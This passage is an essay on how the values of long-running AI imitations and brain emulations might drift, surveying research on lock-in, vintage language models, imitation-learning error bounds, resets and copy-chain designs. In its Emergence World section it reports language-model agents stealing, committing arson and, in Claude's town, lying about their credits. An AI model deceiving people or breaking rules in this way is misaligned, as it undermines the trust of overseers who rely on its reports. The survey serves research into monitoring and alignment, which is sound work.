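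However, a culture's survival is a poor test of whether its values are good. Slave-owning societies lasted for thousands of years, and the campaigners against the slave trade closely resemble the activists Hanson describes. Hanson replies that you can achieve nothing through your descendants in the long run if your way of life dies out. This matters less for an imitation, which doesn't need children to last. Still, Hanson gives good reason not to assume that a new and widely admired norm is an improvement.

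Garfinkel argues that no generation has really chosen its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies would spread. A few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence. But Garfinkel thinks that generations still won't really choose their future as long as competition is strong or societies drift substantially at random.

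Garfinkel also thinks technological and economic changes have shaped societies more than drifting values have. Garfinkel roughly guesses that without those changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Another participant pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, which makes a large difference to animals. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural differences can matter a great deal and last more than a thousand years.

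If Garfinkel is right, an imitation that follows society will end up with values that nobody chose and that partly reflect how other people make a living. Freezing its values would give one generation a choice that earlier ones never had. But as Garfinkel notes, a generation loses by missing that choice only if it would choose something better than what would happen anyway, and few people today would trust the Parliament of 1800 to do so.

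An imitation that follows society may also lead it. If millions of people ask it for advice, some of their opinions will come from the imitation, which will then learn them back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop with a group of *N* members, made up of one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes private measurements and hears the adviser's estimate, which combines everyone's. Let *a* be the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and *b* the weight each person gives to the adviser's. If

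(*N* − 1)*ab* > 1,

the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right answer.

This happens because people count the same evidence more than once. They tell the adviser what they think, hear it back as part of the adviser's estimate, and treat it as new information. The group's confidence grows exponentially while its real evidence grows only steadily, so later measurements hardly matter and early errors persist. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. The final answer could still be close to the truth, and people who understood the loop could allow for it. Moral questions may not have right answers, but the same process could still make a society very sure of opinions it had barely examined.

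Qiu and colleagues also looked for this loop in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards when new versions of the model arrived. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary because other things could have caused the drops.

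### Replacing the merchant with newly copied people

New people could bring new values even if no individual mind changed. Professions already change this way. For example, younger philosophers are more often vegan than older ones. Each newly copied Londoner would also have lived an ordinary human life, so their values would start within the human range.

If each emulated person ran at a thousand times human speed and served for 50 subjective years, the operator would need a new one every 18 days. Ten people would serve in six months, and all would hold the values of 1800. If the operator instead waited 25 calendar years for society to change, each person would serve for 25,000 subjective years. The operator would therefore need two schedules, a short one in subjective time to limit each copy's ageing and a long one in calendar time to bring in people with newer values.

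The people in charge could still preserve old values by choosing whom to copy. In 1800 they would probably have chosen men with property, and they could have kept doing so long after most of the country disagreed with such men. Letting the outgoing emulation choose its successor would be worse, because it could pick whoever was most like itself. Even a random choice would bring in society's current mistakes, including any that earlier emulations had helped to spread.

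### A fast society of imitations

The operator could instead copy several thousand Londoners and run them together, so that they could praise, argue with and correct each other without delay. This would restore the pull towards the average, but the average itself could move. They would live through a thousand years of history in one calendar year, slightly more than has passed since the Norman Conquest.

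Without sugar plantations to profit from, they might condemn slavery within a few subjective decades. But if Garfinkel is right that values often follow economic change, they might develop values that suited their own economy. Copying a worker would cost them little, so they might come to treat short-lived copies much as the merchant's friends treated slaves.

Hanson's worries apply strongly to such a society. It would have a single culture, no wars or famines unless the operator simulated them, and very fast change. If all its members were copies of one person, they would also have learned from the same examples, so their errors would not cancel out. An operator could reduce these problems by starting several societies with different founders and keeping them apart. Comparing them would show where they disagreed, but someone outside would still have only days to decide which had gone wrong.

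Mutual correction can also make false beliefs harder to remove. Qiu and colleagues' general theorem implies that if each member of a society of *N* people gives every other member's view the same weight *w*, the society has no chance of reaching exactly the right answer when (*N* − 1)*w* is greater than 1. With 1,001 members, any weight above one thousandth exceeds this threshold. People tend to trust each individual less in a larger group, so a real society might stay below it. But copies of one person might trust each other unusually strongly, and they would have little independent evidence to share.

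Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized the group's own opinions. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played every person and the authority, so the group was a crude society of copies. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. Because the researchers told the agents to treat the authority as an expert, the result is better evidence about misplaced trust than about how emulated people would behave.

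### What models of past eras capture

Language models trained only on old text offer a rough test of whether an imitation can hold one era's values. TimeCapsuleLLM, which the student Hayk Grigorian trained on London texts published between 1800 and 1875, is the closest of these to a model of the merchant. Its output is not consistently coherent, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Many of its training texts also date from after abolition, so it could not show what a person of 1800 thought.

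Larger models cover later periods. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Talkie, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has 13 billion and was trained on English text published before 1931.

Talkie does reproduce some old attitudes. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's judgments of twelve practices, including paid work by married women, with those of a modern model, GPT-5.5. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten. Talkie's output predicted that interracial marriages would fail because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

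That contrast doesn't show that Talkie matches the opinions of 1930. Yakura and colleagues chose contested moral questions, some because public opinion on them had changed so much. When they compared Talkie with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight of the practices, it agreed with the majority on five, while guessing would get about four. The polls were also taken years after Talkie's texts end, so some of the disagreement could reflect changes in opinion during those years. On euthanasia and on hitting children as a punishment, Talkie answered both ways when asked repeatedly.

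Old text is also a biased sample of old opinion. Yakura and colleagues point out that it over-represents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) stresses that 1930 is only the date of Talkie's latest texts. Talkie may therefore blend the merchant's views with those of his great-grandchildren.

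Talkie was exposed to modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues found that it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, because their filter missed some later text. They also used modern Claude models to train it to hold a conversation, and acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour.

Yakura and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how a frozen imitation might affect living people. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. People who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. They were not reliably more likely to reconsider their own values than people who talked to GPT-5.5. This is mildly reassuring, but sessions typically lasted 22 minutes and the participants knew they were talking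 to a model of the past. A frozen adviser that people trusted and consulted every day might influence them much more.

### Predicting the next change

If moral change had a steady direction, an operator might do better by working out where society was heading than by freezing a mind's values or updating them as society changes. Researchers have looked for such trends in the words people use. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) developed a way to trace attitudes to slavery and democracy through centuries of text. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach, 2023) found the trend described in its title. But *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam) found that different moral concepts rose and fell in English-language books between 1900 and 2007. How people wrote may also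 differ from how they behaved.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to turn prediction into a test for AI systems. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and further trained Llama 3, a modern language model, on each century's texts separately. This gave them stand-ins for people of nine centuries, each in two model sizes. They described each stand-in's values with 19 scores based on its answers to moral questions.

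An AI system then learned from the preferences of each smaller stand-in in turn, from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. One test measured how closely the system's values matched those of the century it had reached, and another measured how closely they matched those of later centuries. In a third, the stand-in also learned from the AI system, to see whether this mutual influence held back moral change.

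Qiu and colleagues compared systems that adopted each century's preferences with systems that extended the trend in those preferences. Suppose one century's stand-in rejects an answer, scored −1, and the next century's stand-in accepts it, scored +1. A straight line through those points predicts +3 for the following century, a much stronger preference than either stand-in expressed.

The best follower scored 7.03 out of 8 on matching the current century. On matching later centuries, the best follower scored 31.7 out of 45, and the best system that extended trends scored 31.3. With a different training method, extending trends beat following by 29.5 to 23.3. In the third test the two were almost level, with 39.0 for extending trends and 38.6 for following. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results give little reason to think that extending trends predicts moral change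 better than assuming values will stay the same.

The scores may also make the task look easier than it is. The tests measure similarity between sets of values, and on some groups of questions all nine stand-ins were similar to begin with. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have changed little, but the similarity could also come from the modern model on which the stand-ins were built. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) reports that models adapted from existing ones leak information between periods, while models trained from scratch do not. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model to clean up the old texts and put them into modern English.

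The leak is easy to see in the thirteenth-century stand-in's sample answer about God and the king. "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God" sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins are limited in how well they can reflect changes in values.

Even with perfect stand-ins, new concepts would be hard to predict from trends in answers to old questions, and much moral progress seems to depend on them. Qiu and colleagues consider this problem fundamental. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin, for example, coined the word "genocide" in the 1940s, so no one surveying London merchants in 1800 could have asked about it.

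## Learned imitators asked to be older than anyone in their data

Records of the past contain nobody who has lived for 300 years, and no concepts invented after the records were made. The lack of such old people matters less for a brain emulation, which could reach that age by running a copy of the original's brain for long enough. A learned imitator has only the records to learn from. It predicts a person's next action from their life so far, and no recorded life is that long.

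### Three ways to continue a history

Suppose a model has imitated a forty-year-old for 260 subjective years. Its training rewarded accurate predictions about people who were at most about 120. Many rules would make the same predictions up to that age and different ones after it, so even perfect accuracy on human records does not determine how the model behaves at 300. Its behaviour then may depend more on how its training method extends patterns than on the person it imitates.

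A learned imitator might keep behaving like someone of an age found in its data. If it can process only the latest year of its history, little besides an occasional date distinguishes its 260th year from its tenth. Its values would hardly drift, which an operator might welcome, but it would be a poor guide to what the original person would have become.

The model might instead play the ancient sage. If the history mentions that the person is 300, the closest matches in the training text are mostly invented figures such as Methuselah, Elina Makropulos, elves and vampires. The model could then act out a writer's idea of great age, which is serene in some stories and cold in others. This change could come as soon as someone mentioned its age, and an operator might mistake it for wisdom. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of several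 language models that tracks how far each is acting as its usual helpful assistant. Pushing the models far from that pattern often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. This is only weak evidence that an imitator would play the sage, because the models were chatbots and nobody had asked them to be old.

The remaining possibility is that small errors feed on themselves until the model no longer resembles anyone. This has the best-developed theory.

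### How small mistakes compound

A program that learns to drive by watching a good driver sees the road almost entirely from the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wide, it sees the road from an angle missing from its data, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let *e* be the imitator's chance of departing from the expert's choice at each step, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of steps. If each step can cost at most 1, then

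extra cost ≤ *e* × *T*²

The chance that the imitator ever leaves the expert's path is at most *eT*, and leaving it can spoil at most *T* steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the number of mistakes does grow this fast in some problems. One example it cites is a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training the program always gets the correct previous item, but afterwards it gets only its own last prediction. Its expected number of mistakes at first grows with the square of the sequence's length. Over a long enough run it is wrong about half the time, however small *e* is.

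Suppose an imitator takes one action per waking minute, 16 hours a day, and *e* is one in a million.

| Length of run | Actions | Worst case if mistakes compound | Expected mistakes if each affects one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 28,800 | 2.9% of actions go wrong | 0.03 |
| One year | 350,400 | 35% | 0.35 |
| One century | 35 million | 100% | 35 |

If errors compound, the guarantee no longer limits how many there can be after less than three years. Keeping errors below 1% of a century's actions in the worst case would take an error rate of about one in 3.5 billion.

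Most mistakes in ordinary life are closer to the last column. Buying the wrong milk, for example, doesn't change the rest of someone's life. But some mistakes change what a predictor should predict next. Suppose a model is imitating an honest person and, by a small error, tells a colleague a lie. Its history is now that of someone who lies to colleagues, and in the training data such people tend to lie again. The real person might have felt ashamed and been more careful afterward. A predictor that infers from the history what kind of person it is imitating could instead come to imitate someone else through a series of plausible steps.

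Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with a common training method, the gap between imitator and expert grows linearly with task length rather than quadratically. This holds if the expert always responds to the same situation in the same way and the imitator applies one rule at every step. If the expert's choices are partly random, as people's seem to be, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen on longer tasks. However, the theory assumes demonstrations as long as the task, which nobody can supply for a task lasting 300 years.

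### Asking the expert

The usual way to limit compounding errors is to ask the expert about situations the imitator gets itself into. Ross and colleagues called their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The imitator first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert states what they would have done at each point. The imitator retrains with those answers added to its data, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the extra loss is roughly *u* × *T* × *e*, where *e* is now the error rate in situations the imitator reaches and *u* is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, *u* is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to time.

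Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both. In the racing game, the learner needed someone who knew what to do when the kart was heading off the track, and such a person was easy to find.

Nobody can play that role for a 300-year-old. The original person, still about forty, could read a summary of the imitator's last 260 years and describe what they would do next, but they would be answering as a forty-year-old reading about someone else's life. Training on such answers would pull the imitator back towards its starting values, which might be a useful safeguard, but it would not teach the imitator how those values would have changed. Asking the oldest living people extends the range only to about 120. A brain emulation that had run for 260 years could answer from experience,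 but an operator would have to decide whether to trust the emulation.

### Cohen's rule for handing back control

The design in *Just Imitate Humans?* is meant to detect when the imitator can't reliably predict what people would do. The imitator assigns a probability to every computer program that might describe how the household of real people behaves. Before each action, it calculates how much information it expects to gain from seeing what the people would do. If that amount is above a threshold *g*, the people choose the action and the imitator updates its probabilities. Otherwise the imitator acts for them, sampling from the programs' blended prediction.

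Cohen gave an error bound for the times when the program acts. If *p* is the probability it currently gives to the true description of the household, then

divergence from the household's real behaviour < *g* / *p*

Divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they are identical. The bound holds because the expected gain is the average divergence of the candidates' predictions from the blend, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, and the true candidate's share of that average can't exceed the whole. If *g* is 0.001 and the true candidate has a probability of 10%, the divergence stays below 0.01. If its probability is one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

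In principle this rule would catch the problem of extreme age. A candidate that stays at a familiar age and one that turns into a sage agree on all the human data but disagree later. If both still had substantial probability, the expected information from the next action would be high, and the program would call in the household. But the people who responded would still be of ordinary age, because 300 subjective years take less than four months at a thousand times human speed.

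Wei Dai raised this difficulty as a problem of memory. Real people can't see everything a much faster imitation has seen, so whenever they step in, they act without most of its experience. The imitation therefore learns to predict people who have forgotten that experience or never had it. Cohen answered that people could review past actions and observations, even if they had time for only the last hundred or so. But Cohen withdrew an earlier suggestion that the imitation could learn new skills from a textbook. Dai then asked whether a perfect version would behave like a person who has amnesia between steps but can read old notes. Cohen agreed, adding that a single step could be a large piece of work. Such an imitation would avoid growing old mainly because it couldn't remember earlier steps.

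Dai also pointed out that people remember the occasions when they stepped in. A candidate program that assumed they would always remember the last action would predict them very well the next time they stepped in, so its probability would jump, however low it had been. Dai suggested telling the program whether real people had chosen the last action. Cohen agreed that this would work and proposed giving it the full record of which actions people had chosen.

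Other objections concerned inputs that no real person had seen. An imitation might realize that its childhood memories were invented, or that the staff it managed were also imitations. Dai doubted that the program could predict people's reactions to such discoveries from ordinary data, and noted that the people themselves might panic. Handing control back to a real person at the keyboard doesn't fully answer this, because that person knows they are real and can only guess how they would react to learning otherwise.

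In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed a more cautious rule for settings that never restart. Their imitator keeps a shortlist of the most likely descriptions of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one description gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.2. In a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, it asked an average of about 487 times over 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit.

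They also proved that the imitator asks questions less often over time, and that events extremely unlikely with the person acting remain unlikely with the imitator acting. A long run seems to need a guarantee like the second, but this one is far too weak to be practical. With the caution setting from the travel agency, the theorem limits only events whose probability with the person acting has more than 40 trillion zeros after the decimal point. The limit also weakens as the run gets longer. The imitator did much better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem is best understood as showing that such guarantees are possible.

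The proof makes two assumptions that matter here. The first is that the candidates include the true description of the person, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The second is that the person behaves the same way whether they or the imitator chose the earlier actions. Dai's memory objection challenges the second assumption, since people remember their own choices better than a log of someone else's. Even if both assumptions held, the imitator would approach the behaviour of the person answering its questions, who is still about forty.

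### Whether imitation can teach someone to keep learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a learned imitator would fail earlier and for a different reason. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he considers a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that watches another program learn an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but the transformer's weights are fixed once its own training ends. To imitate the program's further progress, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, though an ideal predictor with an unlimited computer could do it.

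Byrnes draws the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, because its data contain people at both stages. It can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to follow him into a field that nobody has invented. A community of brilliant people sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would produce new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes expects nothing like that from a sealed community of language models with fixed weights, although he allows that future models might match what the people could do in one minute.

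The post is about knowledge, but its argument also applies to values. Much of what a person cares about after two centuries would come from things they learned in that time, including ideas nobody had thought of when the person was copied. If the imitator can't learn such things, it will probably stay near the values in its data, or play a character. Its values would then drift less than an emulation's, and we would learn less from it about where a person's values lead.

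Some readers replied that a model can write notes to itself, so it needn't do all its learning within the computation for a single word. Byrnes answered with the example of a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed. If it were given textbooks on the subject, he argued, it would have to make sense of them afresh for each word it produced, and its own notes would only add more text it didn't understand. A student with the same books would improve because reading them changes her brain. Byrnes's opponent thought further training could teach a model to write explanations it could absorb quickly, and doubted that anyone could rule this out, but nobody had run the experiment.

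Another reader argued that the limit comes from the transformer architecture, not from imitation itself. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each word, while learning takes many steps that build on each other. A network with a large memory that it rewrites as it goes might imitate a learner for much longer. Byrnes accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone could train such a network to do it.

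In the most relevant reply, a reader described a small experiment that trained a network with a memory of this kind to imitate a simple algorithm for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The training records were 50 steps long, and the network reportedly kept learning successfully until step 100. So an imitator can sometimes continue a learning process to twice the length of anything in its data. A 300-year-old would be about two and a half times as old as the oldest person on record. The experiment was an easier case, though, because a programmer can write the slot-machine rule in a line or two, while nobody can write down how a person's values respond to experience.

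Byrnes's narrow claim about imitation seems plausible for a transformer with fixed weights. Success at new mathematics by today's AI systems wouldn't refute it, since many of them also learn by trial and error, and a program can check their proofs. An operator could likewise let an imitator's weights keep changing. But someone would have to choose what to reward, and after a few centuries the imitator's values might depend more on that choice than on the person it first imitated.

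### Language models that copy their own mistakes

Laboratory tests have found that language models make more errors because of their earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

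To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain errors at rates they chose. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue whatever text they are given. A model given a record full of mistakes continues it with more mistakes, as the imitator of the honest person might continue a record that contained a lie. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task with practice.

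Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason in writing before they answer largely escaped it. One version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So better systems can avoid the effect on a task with a clear right answer. Reasoning may help less with values, because a model can recheck a sum but has no similar way to check how much a person would have cared about a stranger after two centuries.

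Later work on the same family of models suggests that the kind of task also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter accurate over runs in which the running total would have failed, because the counter only needed 1 added each time. Inserting blocks of other text harmed the counter far more than the work within each step. An imitator could similarly keep producing sensible replies after losing track of how long it had lived or what it had promised.

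Lu and colleagues found that chatbots were most likely to drift from their usual character when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models to reflect on their own workings. Keeping the models' internal activity within a set range reduced this drift. Asking an imitation to spend centuries examining its own values resembles pressing a chatbot to reflect on itself, so it might cause drift too. But the character these chatbots drifted from was a company's assistant, which training had added to a model that can play many others. A model trained from the start to imitate one person might drift less.

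### Fifteen days in Emergence World

The longest of these tests, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents in every town. Each agent was a language model with a role, such as scientist or mediator, and lasting records of events, diaries and relationships. The agents could trade, steal, set fire to buildings and vote on laws, and they died if they ran out of energy. All the towns had the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

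| Model | Agents alive after 15 days in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The violations in the table are assaults, thefts and arson. Claude's town had none of these, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none left when the town's accounts showed it still had some. A test that counted only crimes would not have detected these lies.

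Akkil and colleagues call the differences between the last two columns "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it. Grok's violation rate fell about tenfold among other models, which is suggestive, but Grok's own town died out within four days, so the two rates cover different periods and circumstances. The rise for Claude rests on three violations in 8,168 actions, too few to show that the other models made its behaviour worse.

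The results also provide little evidence about change over time. Agents in Gemini's town committed crimes at a roughly constant rate, so they weren't getting worse. In the mixed town, the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the agents had learned restraint or because seven of the ten had died by the end. The towns diverged within the first week, and repeated runs gave broadly similar outcomes. That makes early warning look possible, but two weeks of simulated life can't reveal a change that takes decades.

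The agents were commercial models in assigned roles, not imitations of real people, and the researchers chose cheaper versions over the companies' best. No one asked the agents what they valued at both the start and the end. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to monitor groups of current AI agents than about how a human imitation would age.

### Copies of particular people

A model can show how someone's values would change only if it first captures those values reasonably well. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

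Copies do worse on a stricter measure, the correlation between a person's responses and the copy's. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with copies built from their earlier survey answers and found an average correlation of only about .2 across 19 studies. The measure is stricter because a copy that gives typical answers will often match a typical person without capturing how people differ. The copies' answers also varied less than people's did, which fits earlier findings that many models stay near the population average.

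That tendency matters more over a long run. Before any drift begins, a copy that starts closer to the average than its original has already lost some of what made the original worth choosing. An operator who copied an unusually kind person might get someone of fairly ordinary kindness. This would hardly weaken Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, which requires only that the copy resemble some ordinary person, but it would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the original's record.

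These studies test copies within weeks or months of collecting the data, so they don't show whether a copy changes as its original does. Researchers could test that with existing records by building copies from Dutch panel members' 2008 answers, giving each copy a summary of the next twelve years, and comparing its new answers with the same person's answers in 2020. The model's training text would have to stop at 2008, because later text might already contain the changes the model was supposed to predict. If the copies of 20-year-olds didn't lose interest in stimulation as the real ones did, there would be little reason to trust the same method's account of a 300-year-old.

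## Short-lived copies and periodic resets

If a long job can be split into pieces, an operator may not need to rely on a 300-year-old imitation. The operator can instead start a fresh instance from the same snapshot for each piece. Each instance reads the notes left by earlier ones, works for an hour, a day or a week, and writes its own notes before the operator ends it. Only the notes carry over, so drift along the chain depends on what they can transmit.

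Resets also ease the shortage of data for learned imitators, because researchers could record many people living through a week. With one action a minute and one error in a million, as before, compounding mistakes could spoil at most about 0.7% of the actions in a week, but up to all of the actions in an unbroken century. The same weekly limit applies after every reset, provided mistakes don't carry over through the notes.

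### A century of work in 5,200 lives

A century contains about 5,218 weeks. At a thousand times human speed, each week-long life takes about ten minutes. The last instance starts with the same memories as the first, plus whatever its 5,217 predecessors wrote down.

The notes become a burden as they accumulate. If each instance adds one page that takes two minutes to read, reading them all would fill half of an instance's 112 waking hours after 32 years of work, and all of them after 64. Some instances would therefore have to spend their lives condensing the notes, and summaries tend to preserve conclusions better than the doubts that went with them.

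Notes can also carry values. In the random-walk model, a person's values take yearly steps of 0.2 standard deviations, which comes to about 0.028 a week. Let *x(k)* be how far the values of instance *k* are from the snapshot's when its week ends, and let *c* be the share of that shift that its notes pass on. Then

*x(k + 1)* = *c* × *x(k)* + *e(k)*

where *e(k)* is the new week's random step. This is the earlier model of a pull towards the average, except that the pull is now towards the snapshot. If *c* is below 1, the spread levels off at 0.028/√(1 − *c*²).

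| Share of each shift that the notes pass on | Spread after a century, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 0.62 |
| All, as in an unbroken life | 2.0 |

So resets remove nearly all random drift unless the notes transmit almost everything, but they are less effective against drift in a consistent direction. If something about the work moves every instance by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction, the total shift approaches 0.01/(1 − *c*) standard deviations, which is 0.1 when *c* is 90% and 1 when *c* is 99%.

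Nobody has measured *c*, but it must vary with the task. An engineer's notes on a bridge reveal little about the engineer's values, but notes by someone working out how much strangers matter consist largely of that person's changing values and are written to persuade the next reader. Resets would therefore limit drift much better during a century of engineering than during a century of moral philosophy, which is the work people most want a long-lived imitation to do.

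### Four designs

The idea of resetting emulations to keep their values stable goes back at least to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its operators regularly save each emulation's state and identify the one in which it was most productive. For a short task, they copy that state, let the copy do the work and then delete the copy. For longer tasks, they save a new state once a copy has learned what the job requires, then use that state for the rest of the work. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour, because no copy is tired, distracted or bored.

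The same routine makes the copies' motives predictable. Operators can test copies of one saved state exhaustively, put them in staged situations and inspect their software, and the results apply to every later copy when it starts. The copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values have diverged. Shulman suggests that rival states could let teams of emulations inspect each other's territory for banned weapons, because regular resets would erase the inspectors' memories and keep them from using what they saw in an attack.

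In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson calls short-lived copies "spurs". An emulation makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by its close. Many spur tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. But the emulation that makes them goes on living, and in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson estimates that such longer-lived emulations have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. New spurs inherit any drift in their parent, so using spurs doesn't keep values fixed unless the parent also goes back to a snapshot.

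In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a tree of copies instead of a chain. In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely. Hugh answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones. To prove a theorem, he might ask three copies to prove three smaller results, and each copy might split its task further. If Hugh only passed the question on unchanged, every copy would do the same, and none would ever work on it.

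Suppose each copy works for one day and asks ten questions, and the tree has ten levels. The tree then contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years, though no copy ages more than a day. In a discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Another doubted it, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

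Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, proposed *question-answer counterfactual intervals*. A user receives a large file of random data, called the question, thinks for a day and sends back a file called the answer. The user does this only once. Afterwards, an AI estimates what the user would have sent back if given a different question, such as a request to define human values. It then uses each predicted answer as the next question. This chain of imagined days can continue until an answer opens with an agreed phrase, followed by a mathematical statement of the goal the AI should pursue.

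Every link in Leake's chain is the same person on the same day. The world around the user also starts again, so the user never becomes out of date, but also never learns from later events. The AI can't manipulate the real user, because the user's day ended before the AI began to act. In one version, the file holds a gigabyte. At 250 words a minute, a person could read about 240,000 words in 16 hours, or roughly 0.15% of the file, so most of it would have to be reference material or software. Leake suggests that each day's user could improve the software for the next.

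| Design | Length of one life | What passes on | Where each life starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superorganism | Often under an hour | New snapshots, taken after learning | The most productive saved state |
| Spurs | Hours, up to a working day | The result of the task | A parent that keeps ageing |
| HCH | An hour or a day | Questions down the tree, answers up it | The same person every time |
| Counterfactual intervals | One day | A file of up to a gigabyte | The same person on the same day |

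### The inductive argument for safety

In an online discussion of Christiano's proposals, one participant sketched how one might show that value drift in a system of short-lived copies would not be fatal. The argument works like a proof by induction, which shows that something is true at the start and that each step keeps it true.

1. Almost no single page of text that would ordinarily reach a person corrupts that person's values within an hour.
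2. A person with uncorrupted values writes notes that don't corrupt a fresh copy who reads them for an hour.
3. So the first copy's notes are safe for the second, the second copy's notes are safe for the third, and the whole chain stays sound.

The participant offered this as a sketch of an argument, to show that designers might do better than saying they had run out of ideas for breaking their system, and added that anyone running such a system would need much better evidence than a guess for the starting assumption.

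The "almost" in the starting assumption matters in a long chain because small risks add up, as they do with sudden conversions. If each handover independently has a one in 10,000 chance of passing on something corrupting, a chain of 5,218 week-long lives has about a 41% chance of at least one failure. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 520,000 per handover. Shorter lives give each copy less time to drift, but they also create more handovers. If the lives lasted an hour and ran back to back, the century would contain 876,600 of them, and the failure rate would have to be about one in 87 million.

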